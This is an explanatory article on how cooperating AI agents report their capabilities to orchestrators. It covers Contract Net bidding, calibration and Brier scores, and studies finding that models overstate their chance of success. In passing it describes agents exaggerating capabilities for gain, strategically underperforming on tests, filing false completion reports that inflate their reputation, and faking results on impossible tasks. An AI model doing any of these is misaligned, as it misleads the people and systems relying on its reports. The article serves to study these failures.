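# Misreported capabilities between cooperating AI agents and the coordination failures they cause

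## How AI agents hand work to one another and report what they can do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, choosing each action, such as running code or searching files, after reading the result of the last one. Developers often run several agents together, partly so that agents with different tools can work in parallel and partly so that one agent can check another's output. Usually an orchestrator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, splits the job into tasks and gives each one to a worker agent. The workers send back their results, and the orchestrator combines them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the workers generally cannot see the whole job. If the orchestrator picks the wrong worker, the others would find it hard to notice.

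Suppose an online shop asks an orchestrator to prepare its annual accounts. One task is to find out why the refunds in the shop's database do not match those on its bank statements. The orchestrator can give this task to any of three worker agents. The database agent succeeds at such tasks 50% of the time, the coding agent 80% and the spreadsheet agent 60%, but the orchestrator does not know these figures. It has only capability reports, which are what agents tell others before the work about their skill, chance of success, cost or speed. The database agent reports a 90% chance of success, the coding agent 75% and the spreadsheet agent 60%. The orchestrator picks the database agent, so the chance of a correct answer is 50% instead of the 80% it would have been with the coding agent. This is a misallocation, meaning that a task went to one agent while a better suited one was available.

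### Ways of assigning a task

The simplest arrangement gives each agent a fixed role. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of a software team in which an architect agent, a coder, a tester and a reviewer always work in that order, for up to three rounds, until the reviewer approves the code. No agent in this team has to describe its own skill while the system runs. The designer's decision that an agent with certain instructions codes well enough serves as a kind of capability report, and it applies to every later task. For example, a designer who wrote "database problems go to the database agent" chose which agent would handle a database problem with refunds before anyone had seen that problem.

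In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user defines a subagent (a worker agent started by the agent it reports to) in a text file. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude, acting as the orchestrator, uses the description in that file to decide when to delegate. The file must include a name and a description, but no evidence that the subagent can do the work is required. The user writes the description or asks Claude to write it, so the capability report comes from someone other than the agent it describes.

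Roitman gives sample code for a router that reads agent cards, the standardised descriptions in which agents advertise their skills. The router converts the task and each description into a list of numbers and picks the agent whose list is closest to the task's. This measures only how similar the texts are, so a description full of words about databases and refunds will get a high score whether or not the agent can reconcile an account.

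In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider central registries that would list each agent's skills along with its past activity, completion rate and current availability. They doubt that such registries would scale, and argue for markets in which an orchestrator advertises a task and agents bid for it.

### The Contract Net protocol

Bidding among programs is an old idea. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, worked out a scheme for networks of separate computers and tried it in a simulation of sensors that map vehicle traffic over a wide area. Smith's terms are "manager" for the computer with a task to give out and "contractor" for the one that carries it out; these match the orchestrator and the worker agent. Any computer can play both roles at once for different tasks. A contract goes through these steps:

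1. The orchestrator announces the task. The message contains a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. In Smith's example computer 25 wants signal data, and only computers that have a sensor and stand in area A may bid.
2. Each computer checks for itself whether it meets the conditions and ranks the task against others on offer. When it is idle it can bid. Computer 42 sends its position and the names and types of its three sensors.
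3. The orchestrator ranks the bids and makes an award. It can do so before the deadline if a bid is good enough. Computer 25 gives the contract to computer 42 and specifies two of the three sensors.
4. The worker does the task and reports. A final report carries the results, and the orchestrator can ask for interim reports along the way.

The protocol has no step in which the orchestrator checks a bid, and in 1980 there was little reason to add one. Smith's computers cooperate on a single shared problem, so none of them gains by winning a task it cannot do. The bids also mostly list equipment, such as types of sensor, which a computer can look up and report accurately.

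The scheme also relies on truthful refusals. An orchestrator that gets no bids can ask the computers to either bid immediately or explain that they are busy, are ineligible, or ranked the task low. If every computer answers that it is ineligible, the orchestrator may loosen its conditions. If capable workers wrongly report that they are ineligible, the task could therefore go to less suitable ones.

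Language-model agents fit these assumptions poorly. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) says Contract Net's limits include static capability descriptions and a lack of security mechanisms for verifying them. *COALESCE* (2025) adds that a language model's skills are often qualitative and its execution is probabilistic, which makes its bids hard to evaluate. A claim to be "good at reconciling accounts" is a forecast about work the agent has not yet tried, so it is harder to check than a claim to have a sensor.

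Roitman's version of Contract Net for such agents asks for that forecast directly. Each bid contains a confidence and an estimated time, and the sample code awards the task to the agent with the highest value of

$$\text{confidence} - 0.1 \times \text{estimated seconds}.$$

Each agent reports its own confidence. If the database agent reports 0.9, the coding agent reports 0.75 and their time estimates are equal, the database agent wins. Auctions among coding agents, such as those in the MarketBench experiments, also depend on self-reported forecasts.

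### Why a report is wrong

The database agent's 90% was 40 points too high, and the remedy depends on how the number came about.

The agent may have misjudged itself. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they have their facts wrong. Reid and colleagues describe the abilities of language-model agents as "spiky", with strengths and weaknesses that do not go together as they would in a person. Their example is an agent that summarises market trends flawlessly but cannot reliably read graphs. The database agent might likewise write excellent queries but fail at reading scanned bank statements. Its 90% figure could be a reasonable guess about database work in general. Telling the agent to be honest would not change its report, because it is already giving its own assessment.

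A second possibility is that the agent gains by exaggerating. Perhaps its owner earns a fee for each task, or its training rewarded it for being chosen. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates work to a party with different interests and better information. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they also cite experiments in which models strategically underperformed on tests. They expect this to change once agents act for many different users and companies. An agent that knows its exact chance of success can still report it as 40 percentage points higher, so preventing this kind of overstatement requires changing the reward rather than improving the agent's self-knowledge.

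A description can also be out of date or too loose, even if nobody misjudged or exaggerated anything. In Claude Code, a subagent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it. A user who switches the main conversation to a cheaper model therefore changes the subagent's model too, but its description stays the same. Roitman warns of a related problem in long-running systems, where an orchestrator built for version 2.1 of an agent's card may meet agents still running version 1.3. Reid and colleagues conclude that any agent needs re-testing after a software update. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* addresses loose wording by advising users to state when an agent should be called as well as what it is good at. For example, "Reviews code for security issues before commits" routes better than "security expert", though both could be true of the same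 agent.

An orchestrator can also weigh accurate reports badly, which looks the same from the outside as the failures above. Roitman's formula can do this even when both agents forecast perfectly. If the coding agent bids a confidence of 0.8 and 12 seconds, it scores −0.4. If the database agent bids 0.5 and 5 seconds, it scores 0 and wins. Confidence can only range from 0 to 1, so a difference of ten seconds cancels out the difference between certain success and certain failure. The announcement in the same code also names cost as a criterion, but the formula leaves it out. This is teaching code, and a developer could fix the weighting by changing one number. The fix is harder to find when the orchestrator is a language model that read a page of descriptions and picked one. Anthropic warns that too many specialist agents make automatic delegation less reliable, and that can happen even if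 every description is accurate.

To tell a bad report from a bad decision, one has to compare what the agents said with how their tasks turned out.

### Measuring a forecast

Suppose the database agent stated its chance of success before each of five earlier tasks. An outcome of 1 means success and 0 means failure.

| Task | Stated chance | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
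| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.212 |

The calibration gap is the agent's mean stated chance of success minus its observed success rate. Here it is 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20, so the agent overstated its chances by 20 percentage points on average. A negative gap would mean the agent understated its chances.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean of the last column. If $p_i$ is the stated chance on task $i$, $o_i$ is the outcome and $N$ is the number of tasks, then

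$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that is always certain and always wrong scores 1. One that always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. The database agent scores 0.212.

A forecaster that knew only the agent's overall success rate and predicted 0.6 every time would score 0.24, slightly worse than the database agent. The agent's forecasts are too high but still carry some information, since it gave both of its 0.9s to tasks it completed. Subtracting the gap of 0.20 from each forecast would improve the score to 0.172. An orchestrator can make that correction without the agent's help, provided the gap stays about the same on new tasks.

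Such a subtraction doesn't help when an agent's forecasts are right on average but wrong on individual tasks. The next table shows three agents that each complete tasks 1 and 2 and fail tasks 3 and 4.

| Agent's forecasts | Task 1 (success) | Task 2 (success) | Task 3 (failure) | Task 4 (failure) | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
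| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Backwards | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |

All of them have a gap of zero. An orchestrator that assigned only tasks the agents rated above 0.5 would get two successes from the informative agent and two failures from the backwards one. The flat agent is well calibrated in the strict sense, since half of the tasks it rates at 0.5 succeed, but its forecasts don't help the orchestrator choose which tasks to send it.

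Differences between agents' gaps matter most when choosing among them. If all three of the shop's workers overstated their chances by 15 points, the coding agent would still rank first, at 95% against 75% and 65%. The refunds went to the wrong agent because one worker overstated its chances by 40 points while the others were close to the truth.

### Reports after the work

In a completion report, an agent tells others what it did after the work is over. One counterexample can prove such a report false. For example, a single unmatched refund refutes "I have matched every refund to a bank entry." A capability report that gives a 90% chance of success is harder to check, because the agent could fail once even if the number were right. It takes a run of tasks to show that the number was too high.

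A Claude Code subagent works in a separate context (the text that the model has in view) and returns only a summary. This design is meant to keep search results and file contents out of the main conversation, but an orchestrator that wants to verify the summary has to go back to the files. Software can often be tested with little effort. Anthropic, for example, describes a script that runs the test suite whenever Claude is about to finish and sends it back to work if a test fails. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an orchestrator delegate a task only after splitting it into pieces whose outcomes it can verify.

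Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when agent A delegates to B and B passes part of the work to C, B should check C's work and send A a signed report, which might include a quality score and the computing time used. A then depends on B's ability to judge C, so somebody has to vouch for that ability too.

Completion reports also affect later capability reports. In the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, verified completion releases payment and updates an agent's reputation, which orchestrators consult when they choose a worker. But an unverified report can enter the record just as easily. If the database agent had reported task 2 in the first table as finished and the orchestrator had believed it, the log would show four successes out of five. The calibration gap would fall from 0.20 to zero and the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.092. One false completion report would therefore make the agent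 look like a good judge of its own ability, and an orchestrator that relied on the log would send it more work.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, so even an accurate track record can mislead. If the database agent had completed fifty easy look-ups with no failures, the orchestrator would still learn very little about the refunds from that record.

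## Tests of whether models can predict their own success

In the online shop example, the database agent overstated its chance of success by 40 percentage points. Real models have overstated theirs by about as much in experiments that did not reward exaggeration. Two studies measured this in detail on programming tasks, where running tests on the finished code shows whether it works.

### Forecasts before the attempt

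In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench. Before models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families attempted a task, the researchers asked them to estimate, as a percentage, their chance of solving it correctly in a single attempt. They told each model not to solve the task yet, but that it might have to later and that failing then would be "a very costly mistake". Separately, they had the model attempt the task. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model that can reason at length could solve the task before giving its estimate.

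Despite the warning, every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. The overstatement shrank steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will report its capabilities more accurately.

The forecasts were still somewhat informative, since most models tended to give higher percentages to the tasks they could solve. This ability to rank tasks is called discrimination. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Lowering all of a model's forecasts by 20 points could change its calibration a lot but would not change its AUROC, because the tasks would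 stay in the same order.

### Comparing agents and deciding whether to delegate

Suppose the shop's orchestrator has four new tasks, and the coding agent and the database agent both overstate their chances by 25 points.

| Task | Coding agent, actual chance | Database agent, actual chance | Coding agent, reported | Database agent, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 95% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 75% | 95% |
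| 3 | 40% | 20% | 65% | 45% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 45% | 65% |

If the orchestrator only has to choose between the two agents, it can pick the agent with the higher report each time and be right on all four tasks. This requires discrimination between agents, meaning that on any given task, the agent with the higher report is more likely to succeed.

The orchestrator needs calibrated reports to decide whether to delegate a task at all. Suppose a failure costs the shop as much as a success earns, so a task is worth delegating only if its chance of success is above 50%. The higher report is above 50% on every task, so the orchestrator delegates all four. But even the better agent has only a 40% chance of success on tasks 3 and 4, so the shop would do better to give those to a person.

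If the database agent alone added 25 points, it would win all four tasks, including tasks 1 and 3, where it is the weaker agent. Each agent would still rank its own tasks in the right order, so measuring AUROC separately for each agent would not reveal the problem.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. When one model said yes and another said no, their confidence was barely better than chance at predicting which would do better, and the effect vanished after accounting for differences in overall ability. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. In mathematics, the reasoning models worked out the answer when asked about their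 confidence, which made the subject look like an exception.

These were yes-or-no judgements about questions, so they don't cover differences of degree or the long tasks that agents do. They still suggest that an orchestrator choosing between two models would learn little from their self-reports beyond what their overall success rates show. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) supports this with a test in which six frontier models guessed authors' ages. The models' stated confidence depended mostly on which model was answering, and for five of them it didn't usefully indicate whether the answer was right.

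### Learning from failed contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues had each model play a software contractor that received nine job offers in a row. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for correct code, lost $1 for incorrect code and got nothing if it declined. Earlier offers and results stayed in its context, and the researchers told it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

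The jobs came from 271 tasks that every tested model could solve and 193 that none could. The sequences covered all $2^9 = 512$ possible orders of solvable and unsolvable jobs. Half of the jobs offered were solvable, so a model that accepted every job would make no profit on average, while one that predicted its success perfectly would make 50 cents per offer.

GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, accepting about half the time by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious but no better at telling solvable jobs from unsolvable ones. Other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more with experience. Yet every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50%, even after half its attempts had failed.

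Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' choices were approximately rational given their estimates, and that the inflated estimates made those choices unprofitable. They looked for a cut-off in each model's estimates above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them, allowing the cut-off to vary with how much money the model had. Nearly all decisions fit such a cut-off. A contractor that states a chance $p$ of success expects to earn $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ dollars. At a stated 80% it expects to earn 60 cents, so accepting is reasonable given that estimate. If the actual chance is 50%, it earns nothing on average.

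They also derived a utility function $u(w)$, which describes how much a model values having $w$ dollars. At the cut-off $p_T$ the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

All the resulting functions increased with wealth, as a rational agent's should, but this adds little evidence. The equation can be rearranged to

$$u(w+1)-u(w) = \frac{1-p_T}{p_T}\,\bigl(u(w)-u(w-1)\bigr).$$

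The fraction is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 1, so if one extra dollar has positive value, every other dollar must too, whatever the model decided. The case for rationality therefore depends on finding consistent cut-offs, which is easy for a model that accepts almost everything.

The models were also risk-averse, in that their cut-offs were above 50%. Barkan and colleagues use this to explain how a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts could accompany a large drop in how many offers it accepted. An orchestrator that read only the forecasts would have missed most of the improvement, so it may be worth asking a worker agent whether it would take the job at a stated penalty for failure.

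Better estimates may not always lead to better choices, because an agent that notices a problem may not act on it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested GPT-5.5 on 64 command-line tasks that they had made impossible or ambiguous. It recognised the obstacle in 54 of them (84.4%) but met their strict standard in only 26 (40.6%). That standard required it to abandon the task formally, for the right reason and without faking a result, and part of the gap comes from how much this demands. The test also concerned whether a task could be done at all, not whether this agent had the skill to do it.

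### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents predict their own success better once they have started a task. They gave five OpenAI models and five Claude models 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a script, and after each one it estimated its chance of fixing the issue with the calls it had left. The researchers told the agents that the evaluation measured the accuracy of these estimates rather than success at the repairs.

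All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on repairs that later succeeded and slowly on those that failed, so their AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models got better at ranking the tasks as they worked. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

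*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, running on the same model as the worker, estimated the worker's chance of success. Before the work, it could read the code but not run it. During the work, it read the worker's progress, and afterwards it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). The table shows the average estimates.

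| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Gemini's ordinary reviews predicted 77% success, but only 22% of the patches worked. Its forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so they could differ little between easy and hard tasks.

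Estimates fell during the work, whereas those of the Sonnet models in the earlier study had risen. Confidence dropped about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so an orchestrator that stopped work whenever the estimate dropped would have cut off good attempts about as readily as bad ones. Claude Opus 4.5 understated its chances by 10 points at the last checkpoint, but its estimate rose back to 61% when it saw a finished patch. The two studies may disagree because Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the worker about its own progress. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause is unclear.

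All three models' predictions of success had a slightly higher AUROC when made before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards. The scores were 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers become more confident when a patch looks plausible. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the repair depended on knowing the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

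For all three models, always predicting the model's average success rate would have scored better than any of the forecasts made before or after the work. For GPT-5.2-Codex, always predicting its 35% average gives a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23. Its own forecasts scored 0.33 before the work and 0.40 after it, and the reviews that looked for bugs scored 0.31.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

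Kaddour and colleagues use the term "adversarial prompting" for telling a reviewer to look for bugs. This instruction cut the overstatement in the reviews by 13 to 15 points, and the share of failed patches rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. One patch that failed had added a missing book identifier to the list of fields that a program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that later code would leave the field out of the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

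An instruction like this could help by exposing bad patches or merely by lowering the reviewer's estimates for all patches. It had the second effect on GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failed ones. A simple statistical correction to the ordinary reviews gave better calibration without the extra cost. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on failed patches suggest that both models got better at telling the two apart, but neither difference is statistically significant.

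The instruction also made the models agree less. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When told to look for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. An orchestrator that asks several models for an opinion therefore can't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

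### Results from newer models

Both main studies tested models that their developers have since superseded. The newest models in the first study were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the second study tested the three in the table above. The studies' exact percentages, and patterns such as the Sonnet models' rising confidence, may not hold for current systems.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran the closest repeat on 2026 models in *Blind Spots*. They asked each model for its probability of success before each command-line task, averaged five answers per task, and compared the average with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts. On a set of 100 tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 overstated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small models Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B by 22 and 38. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. GLM-5.2's Brier score on the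 first set was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have got by always predicting its average success rate.

On one of their tasks, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both reported an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. An orchestrator that saw equal reports and routed the task to the cheaper model would have chosen Qwen3.5-9B.

Other recent work finds little sign that newer models are better at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 to predict what they would do on nine evaluations. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. On the one evaluation of capability,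 the correlations were 0.43 and 0.40, but the models mostly struggled with the same subjects, so there was little model-specific self-knowledge to detect. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models controlling embodied agents were generally overconfident about their own progress, whereas the MarketBench experiments found a mixture of over- and underconfidence.

Training can reduce the problem, at least in a small model. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had the older model Qwen2.5-7B state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks, and rewarded it when that confidence matched the final outcome. The average gap between stated confidence and observed success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. It could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it still had more difficulty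 telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its reports would therefore help an orchestrator more in assigning tasks than in deciding when to stop an attempt.

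## MarketBench: coding agents that bid for tasks

Barkan and colleagues let each model use its forecast to accept or decline a contract at a fixed price. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) turned forecasts into prices, so a model's estimate of its own chances determined which tasks it won. In the simulated auctions, the most confident model won about sixteen times as often as another model that solved the same number of tasks.

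### Forecasts of success and cost

Fradkin and Krishnan used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from about a dozen open-source Python projects. Each task comes with tests that check whether a repair works. Before any attempt, six models read the problem statement and test commands, and each stated its chance of completing the task in one attempt and how many tokens it would use. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and providers charge for each one. The actual results came from runs in an environment where the models could run commands, test their code and revise it.

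| Model | Pass rate | Mean stated chance | Calibration gap (points) | Brier skill | Tokens expected (nearest hundred) | Tokens used (nearest hundred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6% | 92.9% | +12.3 | −0.111 | 1,800 | 56,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | −4.1 | +0.060 | 14,800 | 35,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | −1.6 | +0.018 | 18,300 | 53,100 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | −13.3 | −0.111 | 2,600 | 4,000 |
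| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | −17.4 | −0.195 | 2,900 | 25,000 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | −13.9 | −0.305 | 2,600 | 28,300 |

Brier skill is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the score it would have got by always predicting its own pass rate. A negative value means the constant prediction would have scored better.

The pass rates run from 75.3% to 80.6%, a difference of five tasks, while the stated chances of success run from 61.4% to 92.9%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each solved 75 of the 93 tasks, but their average stated chances were 30 percentage points apart.

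Correcting the averages would not have made these two models' forecasts useful, because the forecasts did little to separate the tasks the models could solve from the ones they couldn't. Subtracting 12.3 points from each of Gemini's forecasts would improve its Brier score from about 0.174 to 0.159, but always predicting 80.6% would score 0.156. Adding 17.4 points to each of GPT-5.2's forecasts would bring its score to 0.157. Only the two Claude models beat the constant prediction.

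The GPT models may have understated their abilities partly because they weren't told what tools they would have. According to Fradkin and Krishnan, the prompt contained the task's ID, title, problem statement and test commands, but no description of the tools. In a later test, GPT-5.2 had to submit each repair without running anything, and it solved 48% of 50 tasks even with a second attempt. It solved 74% of the same tasks in the full environment. A forecast of 63% would be too low for the full environment and too high for the restricted test, so a capability report means little unless it specifies the tools.

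Memorised solutions could also have raised the pass rates without raising the forecasts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark related to SWE-bench Lite, is increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its tasks or their solutions in training.

Every model used more tokens than it predicted. The paper's appendix gives the median forecast as 19% of actual use. The main text gives 2%, but *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, a post by the same two authors on the blog Strange Loop Canon, attributes that figure to Gemini alone.

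Missing information about tools probably doesn't explain these errors. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents explored the code with their tools before estimating their token use, and all eight models still underestimated it. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, and it was again much lower for Gemini 3 Pro than for the others. The agents underestimated input tokens most. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so the text it reads soon far exceeds the text it writes. Some of the error is unavoidable, since the most expensive of four runs on the same task typically cost twice as much as the cheapest.

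### From a forecast to a bid

For the auctions, Fradkin and Krishnan calculated each bid from the model's forecasts instead of asking it to name a price. Suppose a worker agent receives $b$ dollars if it succeeds, pays a \$2 penalty if it fails, and pays for its tokens either way. If $p$ is its chance of success, its expected profit is

$$p\,b - 2(1-p) - \text{token cost}.$$

Setting this to zero gives the break-even bid, the lowest price at which the worker does not expect to lose money:

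$$b^* = \frac{\text{token cost} + 2(1-p)}{p}.$$

Each auction had one model and a hidden reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, drawn uniformly from \$0 to \$1. The model won if it bid less than the reserve. The reserve also set the payment, so a model could not earn more per task by bidding above its break-even price.

The next table assumes that an attempt costs \$0.10 in tokens.

| Stated chance | Break-even bid | Chance of winning |
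|---|---|---|
| 92.9% (Gemini's average forecast) | \$0.26 | 74% |
| 80.6% (actual pass rate of Gemini and GPT-5.2) | \$0.61 | 39% |
| 63.2% (GPT-5.2's average forecast) | \$1.32 | 0% |

The penalty accounts for most of the difference. At a stated 92.9% the worker expects to lose 14 cents to penalties per attempt, and at 63.2% it expects to lose 74 cents. It has to recover these losses from the attempts that succeed.

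In the simulation, Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. Gemini did better than the 74% in the example because it also expected to use almost no tokens. With a token cost of zero, a forecast of 92.9% gives a bid of \$0.15, which wins 85% of the time. A bid can be below \$1 only if $2(1-p) < p$, so even with free tokens a model had to state a chance above two thirds to win. GPT-5.2 won some auctions only because its forecasts varied from task to task and some exceeded two thirds.

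An underconfident agent therefore asks too high a price and gets hardly any work, which can also make its error hard to detect. An orchestrator that learned only from completed tasks would soon discover that Gemini failed more often than it predicted, but it would see few results from GPT-5.2 to show that its forecasts were too low.

GPT-5.2 earned an average of \$0.006 per task, but would have earned \$0.385 if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Gemini earned the most of any model, \$0.303, but this figure appears to leave out most of the penalties for failure. If Gemini had bid \$0.15 every time and succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks it won, it would have made about \$0.06 per task after paying \$2 for each failure, before token costs. A model that always stated the correct 80.6% would bid \$0.48, win about half its auctions and make \$0.11 per task. Under the payment rule as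 written, Gemini's overconfidence would therefore have lowered its earnings even though it won more tasks.

### Showing models their own record

Fradkin and Krishnan next put a short "self-knowledge card" before the question. The card gave the model's pass rate on the other tasks, its average stated chance on them, and how far its token use had exceeded its estimates. If at least five of those tasks came from the same software project, the card added the pass rate and average stated chance for that project. They asked the model to start from this history and adjust for the task at hand.

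For example, Claude Opus 4.5's card for a task from the mathematics library SymPy listed a pass rate of 81.5% over 92 other tasks and an average forecast of 76.6%. On the 21 of those tasks that came from SymPy, Opus had a pass rate of 85.7% and an average forecast of 68.0%. It typically used 2.4 times as many tokens as it had estimated.

| Average over six models | Without the card | With the card |
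|---|---|---|
| Stated chance (actual pass rate 79.0%) | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Brier score | 0.1835 | 0.1693 |
| Median ratio of expected to actual tokens | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Profit per task | \$0.085 | \$0.082 |

The stated chances moved close to the truth, and wins shifted from Gemini to the OpenAI models. But the models could have improved as much by ignoring the task and copying the overall pass rate from their cards, which would also have given a Brier score of about 0.169. An orchestrator with the same records could use that pass rate itself.

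Average profit did not rise, and the gap between it and the profit with perfect knowledge barely shrank, from \$0.24 to \$0.23. According to Strange Loop Canon, the card improved the models' average calibration but gave them too little information about individual tasks. The simulation's profit figures may also have hidden some benefit. When Gemini is less confident, it wins fewer tasks and earns less, but it also pays fewer penalties, which the figures do not appear to count fully.

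### A live test on 50 tasks

The simulated auctions never put two models in competition. Fradkin and Krishnan did this in a second experiment, in which all six models bid on each of 50 tasks from the same set. Each bid included an asking price and a stated chance of success, and the orchestrator gave the task to the worker with the highest value of

$$p\,(90 - \text{ask}) - (1-p)\times\text{penalty} - \text{expected cost}.$$

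A solved task was worth 90 internal credits. If the first worker failed, a different one made the second and final attempt. Workers could not run the tests before submitting a repair, so they failed more often than in the full environment.

The penalty for failing was proportional to $0.5 + p$, so it was larger for workers that stated a higher chance of success. Overconfident workers still ranked highly, because the score multiplies the penalty by the worker's own stated chance of failure. This product is proportional to 0.20 × 1.30 = 0.26 for a worker that states 80%, but only 0.07 × 1.43 ≈ 0.10 for one that states 93%. Above 25%, each increase in the stated chance of success lowers the expected penalty in the score and raises the expected reward.

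| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market, with each worker's history added before bidding | 28 |
| Central router | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |

The market's first run solved five more tasks than GPT-5.2 working alone. Of the 17 tasks that only one of the two solved, the market solved 11 and GPT-5.2 solved 6. If the two arrangements were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. The market also used a third more tokens, because several workers read each task before one of them started on it.

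The market also had an advantage unrelated to bidding, since a second attempt went to a different model, while GPT-5.2 alone had to retry its own failures. To separate this advantage from the effect of bidding, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the bids with a central router. The router was a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which assigned the work based on the tasks, the names of the available models, hints about their costs and summaries of their reputations. The workers and the time limit stayed the same. With the router, the workers solved 27 tasks, compared with 23 in the market's second run.

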